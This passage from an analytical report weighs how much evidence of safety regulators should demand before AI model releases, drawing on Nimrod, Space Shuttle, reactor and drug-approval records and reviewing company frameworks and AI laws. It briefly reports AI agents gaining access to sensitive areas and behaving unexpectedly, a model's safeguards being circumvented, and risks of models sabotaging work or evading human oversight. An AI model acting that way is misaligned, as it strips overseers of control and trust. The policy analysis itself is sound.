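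But the critics' argument is mostly about how much proof to require, not who should provide it. In *Addington*, the Court treated these questions separately, leaving the burden on the state but choosing a standard the state could meet. A regulator could likewise make developers prove safety without demanding certainty.

A refusal can also be temporary. Suppose a safe model's benefit is spread evenly over ten years and testing delays release by one year. At L = 5B, waiting for the strong test is still worth about 0.74B, compared with 0.4B for releasing the untested model immediately. The critics have a better case when no available test could satisfy the reviewer, because then nobody knows how long the delay will last.

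## How the two standards have done in other industries

Nobody yet has the figures to set such thresholds for AI. Older industries have records of what reviewers approved on incomplete evidence and what happened afterwards, but few of these industries used a purely all-or-nothing or purely graded standard.

### The Nimrod's open hazards

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

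Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft, so that engineers would find and deal with catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. BAE Systems, the successor to the manufacturer of the Nimrod, did most of the work on that aircraft's safety case. According to the summary in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed Nimrod XV230 was in both groups.

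At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately withheld the number of hazards that remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and wrongly rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. BAE replied that the cause "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). Most of the wreckage disappeared, but British and American air safety agencies confirmed the main findings about the fire.

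A rule against open hazards would have stopped the 2004 handover if anyone had checked for them. It might not have saved the aircraft, because the ministry's team later closed the hazard on paper by giving it an acceptable grade. An all-or-nothing rule would therefore also have needed a check on whether the evidence justified closing each hazard. The grade failed for the same reason, since nobody had properly assessed the hazard.

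Haddon-Cave added in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, and that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had any part in it. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

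In the speech, Haddon-Cave also criticised military safety cases in general for giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, which is a danger with any rule that treats all gaps alike. But he still considers safety cases invaluable, and wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would stop assuming safety. The ministry's current manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, requires the person responsible for an aircraft to confirm that every risk is as low as reasonably practicable and that the remaining risk is "Tolerable" given the benefits of flying. The second condition depends on the same kind of judgement that went wrong with the fire hazard.

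### Two estimates for the Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

NASA eventually flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, or about one per 68 missions. The chance of losing at least two would have been about 39% if the engineers' figure had been right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right.

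The managers had not calibrated their figure against any record of failures. NASA's range safety officer had such a record, in which 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that great care might bring the rate for such rockets slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and said that crewed programmes relied on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probabilities. The managers' mistake is weak evidence against graded standards because they had rejected the data that would have corrected it.

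NASA also had pass-or-fail rules, but it loosened them. To certify an engine for a given running time, it originally required two sample engines to run for twice that long without failing. America's aviation regulator had a similar rule and counted any crack in a turbine blade as a failure. NASA later applied the rule to individual parts instead of whole engines. For one set of blades, it then dropped the doubling and allowed 1,375 seconds at full power, a running time at which inspectors had already found cracks. Finally, it counted only a complete break in a blade as a failure, and Feynman wrote that no engine had yet failed under that definition.

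The designers of the rubber seals that failed on Challenger did not intend them to erode at all, but on an earlier flight hot gas had eaten through a third of a seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut to the depth of its full radius, so officials said they had a "safety factor of three". A strict rule that counted any erosion as a failure would have grounded the Shuttle before Challenger's last flight, but NASA could redefine the rule it had to obey.

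Safe flights encouraged the loosening, but in hindsight they were partly luck. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used a later risk model and 30 years of experience to estimate the risk at each stage. The estimate for the first flight was 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger. At 1 in 12, NASA had only about a 12% chance of completing the 24 earlier flights without a loss. Even someone who knew only about those 24 successes should have put the risk on the next flight at about 1 in 26, by the formula Littlewood and Strigini give for a run of successes.

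After Challenger, NASA began to use numerical risk assessment extensively, as Safie and Fuller describe. Its estimates improved greatly but were still too favourable. Later studies put the risk at between 1 in 90 and 1 in 234, according to a chart that Benjamin and colleagues reproduce. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, blame much of the optimism on models that counted hardware failures but left out human mistakes. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a wrong number in the flight software. Software checkers missed the error, and launch site staff noticed something odd but did not pursue it.

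### What the reactor studies found

Reactor engineers wanted to know the probability of accidents long before they could calculate it. In 1950 an American safety committee said that its concerns would disappear if someone could show that the probability of a reactor disaster was only one in a million. General Electric tried to estimate such probabilities, but too few reactors had run for long enough, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Regulators instead asked whether a plant could survive a specified set of accidents, above all the sudden break of a large pipe.

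The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) was the first full probabilistic assessment of a nuclear plant. It estimated that an American reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt in any year. Benjamin and colleagues compared this estimate with the three core melts (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) that occurred worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years up to 2014. That rate, 1 in 5,000 reactor-years, is four times the estimate. The first two happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, at ten times the estimated rate.

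Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. But if 1 in 20,000 had been correct for all these reactors, the chance of three or more accidents would have been only about 4%. Counting the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima separately would raise the observed rate to 1 in 3,000. On the other hand, the study did not cover Soviet designs such as Chernobyl's.

The study was more useful for identifying what could go wrong. It found that small coolant leaks and operator errors contributed significantly to the risk of a meltdown, while the licensing rules had focused on large breaks. In early 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and accepted a review group's criticism of its absolute risk figures. Two months later, a small leak and operator error led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. According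 to a history published by the NRC, the accident "saved a report". By 1982 the commission's chairman considered risk assessment important to licensing, new designs and inspections.

The study had identified the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island, but Benjamin and colleagues class the accident as missed because the study left out the poor instruments that kept operators from understanding what was happening. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to use such figures mainly for finding weak points.

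British regulators have also generally been unwilling to accept a claim that the software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency fails less than about once in 10,000 demands. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 by testing alone takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Running several copies of the program doesn't help, because every copy contains the same faults. An operator who needs a lower failure rate therefore has to add a second shutdown system that works in a different way, such as one without software.

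A cap of this kind combines the two standards, since reviewers grade the evidence but give it no credit beyond a fixed point. It would suit AI safety cases that rest on one kind of test, because the developer would need a different kind of evidence to claim a lower risk than the cap allows.

### Drugs approved before the proof

Drug regulators have deliberately accepted incomplete evidence. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious conditions based on surrogate measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks, that are reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm that the drug helps patients. If the benefit is not confirmed, the FDA can withdraw the approval. This combines the two standards by setting a minimum level of evidence for approval and a deadline for the rest.

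For cancer drugs, the later evidence has often been disappointing. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for a particular drug and disease. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of them (43%). The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 (63%) to regular approval. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn ten (22%), and the remaining seven (15%) were still awaiting a decision. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) points out that those seven had no results yet. Without them, 20 of 39 approvals, or just over half, had a proven benefit.

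At least nine drugs in the group therefore moved to regular approval without showing either benefit. Cliff, the study's senior author, told AACR that the FDA then loses much of its leverage to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 American cancer drugs awaiting confirmation had passed their deadlines. A long delay is some evidence that a drug is less beneficial, because *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most beneficial drugs tend to finish their trials soonest.

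Enforcement has improved in some respects. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, and Congress has since given the FDA power to withdraw drugs more quickly if their benefits remain unconfirmed (HealthDay, 2024).

Waiting for full evidence would also have meant earlier deaths for some patients. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated what older Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme, gained from 90 accelerated approvals. About 179,000 patients got a drug early and gained about 76,000 years of life in total, an average of five months each. But three approvals provided 68% of the gain, 41 provided none, and four appear to have shortened lives. About 17% of the patients received a drug for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew, and early access cost Medicare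 an extra $20.1 billion.

Some other estimates of the harm from delay are less balanced. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* calculated that approving a cancer drug one year sooner could save a median of 79,920 years of life worldwide. But it used 27 trials in which the drug had improved survival, so its figure is the harm from delaying a drug that works. A reviewer deciding whether to wait doesn't yet know if the drug works, so Naci and colleagues' figures, which include the failures, are more useful for that decision.

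*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that a 1962 law requiring proof of effectiveness had slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving their safety. It also cites an analysis of trials for fatal illnesses. Trials usually limit an ineffective drug's chance of passing by luck to 2.5%, but the analysis found that the best limit for pancreatic cancer would be about 24% to 28%, because patients lose little by trying a drug that fails and a great deal by missing one that works. The same reasoning applies in the rule for releasing a model when the loss is small compared with the benefit.

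### Carrying the record over to AI

A catastrophic AI model would reverse that ratio, and the loss would fall on people who had never agreed to take the risk. Accelerated approval also depends on being able to withdraw a product, which a developer cannot do once outsiders have copied a model. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* reports that cancer drugs took a median of 3.1 years to move from accelerated to regular approval. An AI developer would have replaced its model several times in that period. Accepting a model before confirming its safety makes sense only when the evidence will arrive within weeks, as with the rates of common misbehaviour that OpenAI compared with its predictions, and when the developer can still stop the harm.

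The engineering record is more useful as a warning about new systems. Risk assessments usually model a mature rocket, after tests and early flights have exposed its worst faults, so they underestimate how often new rockets fail, according to Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*. Benjamin and colleagues estimated how much higher the real risk was than the risk from causes that engineers already understood:

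| System | Real risk, as a multiple of the risk from known causes |
|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets, early flights | About 10 |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Space Shuttle, before its 25th flight | About 5 |
| Atlas rocket, early flights | About 3 |
| Delta rocket, early flights | About 1 |

Multiples of this size could change a decision about AI. In the running example, a model that passed the strong test had a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, and a reviewer facing a loss 50 times the benefit could accept up to 2%. Tripling the risk gives 1.7%, which is still acceptable, but multiplying it by five gives 2.9%, which is not. The right multiple for AI could easily be higher, because engineers understood rockets and reactors much better than anyone understands a large language model.

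The Delta rocket had no early surprises because it was based on an older rocket, the Thor. Thor had failed in five of its first ten launches, but Delta's engineers knew which components had failed, so they could replace those and keep the rest. A developer might compare its new model to the Delta, but it cannot carry over the old model's tested parts in the same way, and fixing the old model's known faults doesn't show that the new one has no others.

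Rapid change also makes the record of past releases less reassuring. For the rockets and the Shuttle, the chance of a loss typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each problem once it appeared. Even then, a change made for an unrelated reason could undo the progress. To comply with a government directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank. More debris then hit the spacecraft, and the risk of losing it rose by about 80%. AI developers change far more than that between models. A reviewer should therefore be slow to rely on an old safety case for a new model, and should ask for fresh evidence on every claim the changes could affect.

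In these histories, graded estimates were most accurate when they were based on counts of past failures, as the Shuttle engineers' figure appears to have been. AI has almost no such counts for catastrophes, so its reviewers are closer to General Electric's position in the 1950s. This lack of data favours fixed requirements for the worst harms. But the history of the Shuttle's engine rules suggests that a developer shouldn't be able to rewrite those requirements alone, and the Nimrod case suggests that someone has to read the evidence as well as confirm that it exists.

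### The cases nobody investigates

The Nimrod and the Shuttle are famous because people died, which biases the comparison. Suppose that 90% of all safety cases had open hazards that made no difference to safety. Nine out of ten accident inquiries would still find open hazards, and each would probably recommend closing them. To learn whether open hazards lead to accidents, researchers also need to know how common they are in systems that never had an accident.

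Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, found little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve. Few safety cases are public, and the field lacks controlled studies. The paper adds that rival approaches, such as detailed standards for each industry, are credible, but that most safety activities have never been properly tested either.

The Nimrod fire is weak statistical evidence. BAE left 40% of the hazards open, so the hazard behind the fire had a 40% chance of being open even if leaving hazards open made no difference. If open hazards caused every accident, that chance would be 100%, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 2.5. The inquiry is persuasive because it traced how the failure to assess that hazard allowed the fire.

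Accidents also make lenient decisions look worse than strict ones. A crash leads to an inquiry, but nobody investigates the death of a patient who might have lived if a regulator had approved a drug sooner. The drug studies and the counts of launches and reactor-years include the successes, so they deserve more weight than the famous disasters.

AI developers could start a similar record now by listing the evidence missing at each release, then reporting what they later learned about the model. Learning anything about rare catastrophes this way would take many years, but the record could soon show whether models released with gaps in their testing are more capable, or misbehave more often, than their developers had claimed.

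## What company frameworks and AI laws now require

AI companies wrote most of the current rules on what evidence they need. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. These frameworks list the dangerous abilities a company tests for and the safeguards it will add when a model has them. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. Almost none of the resulting rules stop a model simply because a test result is missing. Some instead call for stronger safeguards, and others have no effect unless the company had promised to produce the evidence.

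### Failing to rule out a danger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally relied on rule-out tests, which are evaluations meant to show that a model is below a capability threshold. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as if the model had crossed it and move up to the next set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL).

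Claude Opus 4 triggered the rule in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial described in the model's system card, people using Opus 4 drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and their plans scored about 2.5 times as high as those of a group with only the internet. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore released Opus 4 with filters that block help with such weapons and with tighter security against theft of the model.

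Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards because it lacked evidence of safety. More than nine months later, it had paid for a large randomised trial but still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm and was acting as a precaution. It gave much the same reason in February 2026 for applying its "High" cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

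In all these cases the missing evidence defeated one argument, that the model lacked the ability, and the developer switched to another, that its safeguards would contain the ability if the model had it. The threshold formula in the section on burdens of proof left out this option because it compared only release and refusal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that safeguards cost a tenth of the model's benefit, since they sometimes block legitimate users, and prevent 95% of the loss if the model is dangerous. Releasing the model with safeguards is then worth, on average:

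(1 − p) × 0.9B − p × 0.05 × L

For an untested model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, the options compare as follows:

| Decision | L = 5B | L = 50B | L = 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 0.40B | −4.1B | −99.1B |
| Release with safeguards | 0.79B | 0.56B | −4.2B |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At L = 50B, the reviewer should refuse an untested model without safeguards, but it is worth releasing with them. Adding safeguards is the best choice whenever the chance of danger is between about 0.2% and 26%, so the reviewer doesn't need a precise estimate. This helps when nobody can calibrate the estimate.

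The advantage depends on the assumption that safeguards prevent 95% of the loss. In the middle column, they have to prevent at least 84% for release to beat refusal, so the developer still needs good evidence, but about its filters and security rather than the model's abilities. At L = 1,000B, even 95% is too low. A rule-out test is therefore a sensible way to handle missing evidence about misuse that filters can catch. It works much less well for abilities such as fully automated AI research, for which nobody has shown that any safeguard is good enough.

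### How Anthropic applied its own rule

Anthropic (2026) lists, on the web page for its policy, several ways it fell short of its own requirements in the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason in writing or choosing the best of several attempts. The policy also called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model grew six times larger in effective scale. The evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer, and Anthropic admitted that its methods could not predict it with confidence.

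Anthropic did not hold back any model over these gaps. It judged that they posed minimal risk, disclosed them, and changed its policy to extend the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, and a three-day delay probably didn't matter, but it alone decided that its own weak tests were good enough.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders. The company called the revision minor. It may have had good reasons, since few companies could stop a skilled employee with authorised access. Still, Anthropic narrowed the requirement just before first having to meet it, much as NASA had narrowed its rules for engines.

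Anthropic's policy required an "affirmative case" for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The case had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing aims of its own and explain how Anthropic had dealt with them. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the capability threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was a graded response to a yes-or-no rule.

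### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The old one had implied that the company would stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new one removes that language. Williams and Freund list what else changed:

- Anthropic no longer commits to an affirmative case for models that can automate research. It recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" at a new, higher threshold.
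- Security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model is now also a recommendation to the industry.
- The policy sets out safeguards for the next level of capability only, where it used to look two levels ahead.
- Radiological and nuclear weapons are no longer among its risk categories, and its references to cyber operations have gone.

The last change affects the cyber safety case, this report's main example. Cyber had never been a formal category in the policy, only an ability that Anthropic was actively assessing, but version 3.0 doesn't mention it. That version therefore wouldn't require a developer to produce a cyber safety case. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think a cyber catastrophe unlikely, though the company gave no explanation. Within two months, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues expected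 its public release to add greatly to cybercrime.

Some requirements are still fixed. Anthropic promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that cross its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. It has not weakened any existing safeguard, and it promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is more effective at comparable cost.

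The main replacement for the old promises is the risk report, which Anthropic has committed to publishing every three to six months. It must cover every publicly deployed model and any internal models that could pose significant extra risk. Besides describing test results and safeguards, each report must assess the overall level of risk and the company's marginal contribution to it, and explain why the company decided to go ahead. If that decision rests partly on the company's marginal contribution, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. Outside review is required only if two conditions are both met: the model is "highly capable", which is a very high threshold, and the company considers the report significantly redacted.

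Marginal risk figures are easy to abuse. Suppose ten companies each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully report that it added very little, though together they have added a full percentage point. Requiring companies to report overall risk as well as marginal risk makes the combined increase visible, but doesn't oblige any of them to stop releasing models.

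Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argues that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had felt this pressure at Anthropic. He doesn't think it led the company to make unreasonable decisions, but he expected it to grow because the next level seemed to require security against state-backed thieves. He saw no way to achieve that within about two years without halting development or coming close to it. Williams and Freund note a related claim that no one can currently achieve the highest level of security described by the research organisation RAND.

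Karnofsky also argues that a company may be unable to show that a risk is low long before anybody can show that it is high, as happened with Opus 4 and biological weapons. A company that paused alone during that period would have no evidence of high risk to point to, and the rest of the world might take the pause as a false alarm. He therefore prefers ambitious but achievable goals, with embarrassment as the penalty for missing them. Anthropic now publishes such goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

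This is a good argument that a lone pause would fail as a warning, but a much weaker one that release is acceptable. Under the formula, if the possible loss is large, being unable to show that the risk is low is reason enough to refuse a model, even when there is little evidence of danger. Rivals' behaviour can change that conclusion, so Karnofsky's case rests on the collective problem, as Greenblatt's did. Williams and Freund think that problem is real, but they point out that by its own logic Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it is.

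Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but it softened as they studied the details. They had never thought a pause likely, and the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would break. They also value the reports on internal models, which no other company provides in a structured way. However, Anthropic still largely judges itself, and they expect the change to make the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. They worry, too, that other companies will weaken their promises without adding the transparency.

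Their assessment doesn't stress a gap in version 3.0 as a standard of evidence. Anthropic grades the risk in its reports, but for most hazards the policy sets no level at which the company would have to stop. Anthropic could conclude in a report that the risk was unacceptably high and still defend the release.

Three revisions followed by the end of May 2026. Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewer, which partly addresses the complaint about self-assessment. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

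Version 3.1 also clarified the threshold for AI research, which a model crosses if it can compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic means progress in the overall capabilities of AI, not the productivity of its researchers. The threshold is still hard to apply. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration used a later baseline and looked at well-specified tasks, so it isn't directly comparable to the threshold. But a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times includes the threshold of two, so it couldn't settle whether a model has the ability.

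### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company last rewrote substantially in April 2025, keeps more of the older structure. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so its commitments already depended on rivals ten months before Anthropic made the same point so prominently.

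The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, comes closest to asking for safety cases by name. The company sets "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning tests with an alert point below each level. Once a model reaches a level, a company body must judge the safety case adequate before general release. For some abilities related to AI research, the same applies to large-scale use inside the company. In August 2025, DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert point for chemical and biological risks. It added safeguards while it kept investigating whether the model had reached the critical capability level.

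All three companies have responded to doubt about biological weapons in much the same way. DeepMind's alert points have the practical advantage of leaving time to gather the missing evidence before the company needs it. OpenAI's and DeepMind's frameworks both depend on the words "sufficiently" and "adequate", and each company decides what they mean.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score only 52%. Almost no company stated a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or the capabilities at which it would pause development, and few had a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

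A company may do more than it writes down, so a low score doesn't prove that it behaves badly. But without a stated tolerance, an outsider can't tell how much confidence a safety case needs or whether a gap should have stopped a release. The scores predate version 3.0, which moved Anthropic further from a commitment to pause.

### A veto before training

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply earlier, during training. The written safety argument must cover three layers of protection: training that gives the model the right aims, containment that keeps it inside its test environment, and monitoring that catches it if the first two fail. The training team must also answer a colleague's dissent report. Bu reports that the leaders with a veto include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

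Individual vetoes make the review stricter than a majority vote. Suppose each of three reviewers would object to 60% of unsafe runs and 10% of safe ones, and they judge independently:

| Rule | Unsafe runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can veto | 94% | 27% |
| Two of the three must object | 65% | 3% |

The first rule suits a decision in which approving an unsafe run does far more harm than delaying a safe one. In practice the reviewers are not independent, because they read the same file and work for the same company, so the 94% is too high. The dissent report should help by giving them a second account of the evidence. OpenAI also wants performance reviews to hold the leaders responsible for a run accountable for its safety argument, although the same reviews presumably reward them for finishing models.

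Two of the rules are all-or-nothing. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety argument, the company must have a plan ready for pausing every run that depends on that argument. The first rule is unusually robust because software can enforce it without anyone having to judge the evidence or stand up to an executive. But it only covers dangers that the monitoring detects, and someone can acknowledge an alert promptly without solving the problem.

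Other provisions preserve evidence that might go missing. Developers should keep tamper-proof records of what their agents did in training, testing and internal use. Auditors should have enough access to check the argument. The company should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, such as to generate training data or grade another model. After a serious incident, the company should publish its findings.

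Earlier on the day the guidelines came out, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its newest models after a growing number of reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings "emergent complexity". It has not said how strong the argument for a training run must be, so the standard depends on what the most cautious reviewer will accept.

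### What the laws ask for

A law could set the threshold that companies leave out, and the European Union has come closest to doing so. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to fulfil them. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must define in advance what risk they will accept, with a margin for the limits of their tests, and may go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable.

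For each model, signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this conclusion and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This amounts to a short safety case with a list of its possible defeaters. A signatory with no evidence about a serious risk cannot honestly complete the report, so the requirement is a demand for evidence of safety. Its weakness is that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a lenient company can choose criteria it knows it will meet.

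Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on developers. It can demand information, run its own evaluations of a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers to challenge a company's criteria if it has the staff to understand the evidence.

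California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report on the risks of each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law sets no minimum standard of evidence, so a developer that never tested whether a model could help someone attack a power grid would violate the law only if its own framework had promised that test.

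SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This helps meet one condition of Grossman's argument about sellers, which is that they can stay silent but cannot lie. A reviewer in California therefore has more reason to believe what a developer discloses and to be suspicious of what it leaves out.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The financial news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was the only provision that would have required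 an assessment of the model itself rather than the developer's paperwork, and the governor negotiated amendments that removed it.

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first state law in the US to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits should catch a company that skips a test it promised or reports the wrong result. But a company that promised very little would still pass an audit of whether it followed its own framework.

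These laws hold companies to what they write, which gives companies a reason to write less. Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for its statutory duties, so it doesn't use its Responsible Scaling Policy to meet them. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, while the company's Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. The Frontier Governance Framework covers released models, and OpenAI says it also covers internal models "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting round human oversight.

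Companies have innocent reasons to keep their voluntary commitments separate from their legal ones. Each statute uses different vocabulary, and a company may be more willing to experiment with voluntary safety practices if changing them can't lead to a fine. But the company's most demanding promises about evidence may then be the hardest for a regulator to enforce.

### Who can stop a release?

The United States has no general federal rule requiring evidence before a frontier model's release. On 12 June 2026, however, the government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 that effectively suspended access worldwide. The think tank Third Way says in *Check Before Launch* that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The order did not follow from any systematic finding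 that Fable 5 was riskier than other models. Third Way uses the episode to argue for mandatory vetting, on the grounds that clearance means little to the public unless someone has judged the model on the evidence.

How much vetting achieves depends on what happens when the evaluators run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could go ahead, so missing evidence would count in the developer's favour. If CAISI could finish only three out of every five evaluations in time, two models in five would be released unexamined, and a developer might improve its chances of avoiding evaluation by being slow to give CAISI access.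 The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. It also found that the framework attached duties and liability to "severe risk" without defining the term.

Britain has a respected testing body but no law behind it. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's AI safety arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The fifth is the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". The committee also found no definition of acceptable risk, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no powers to restrict or halt a model.

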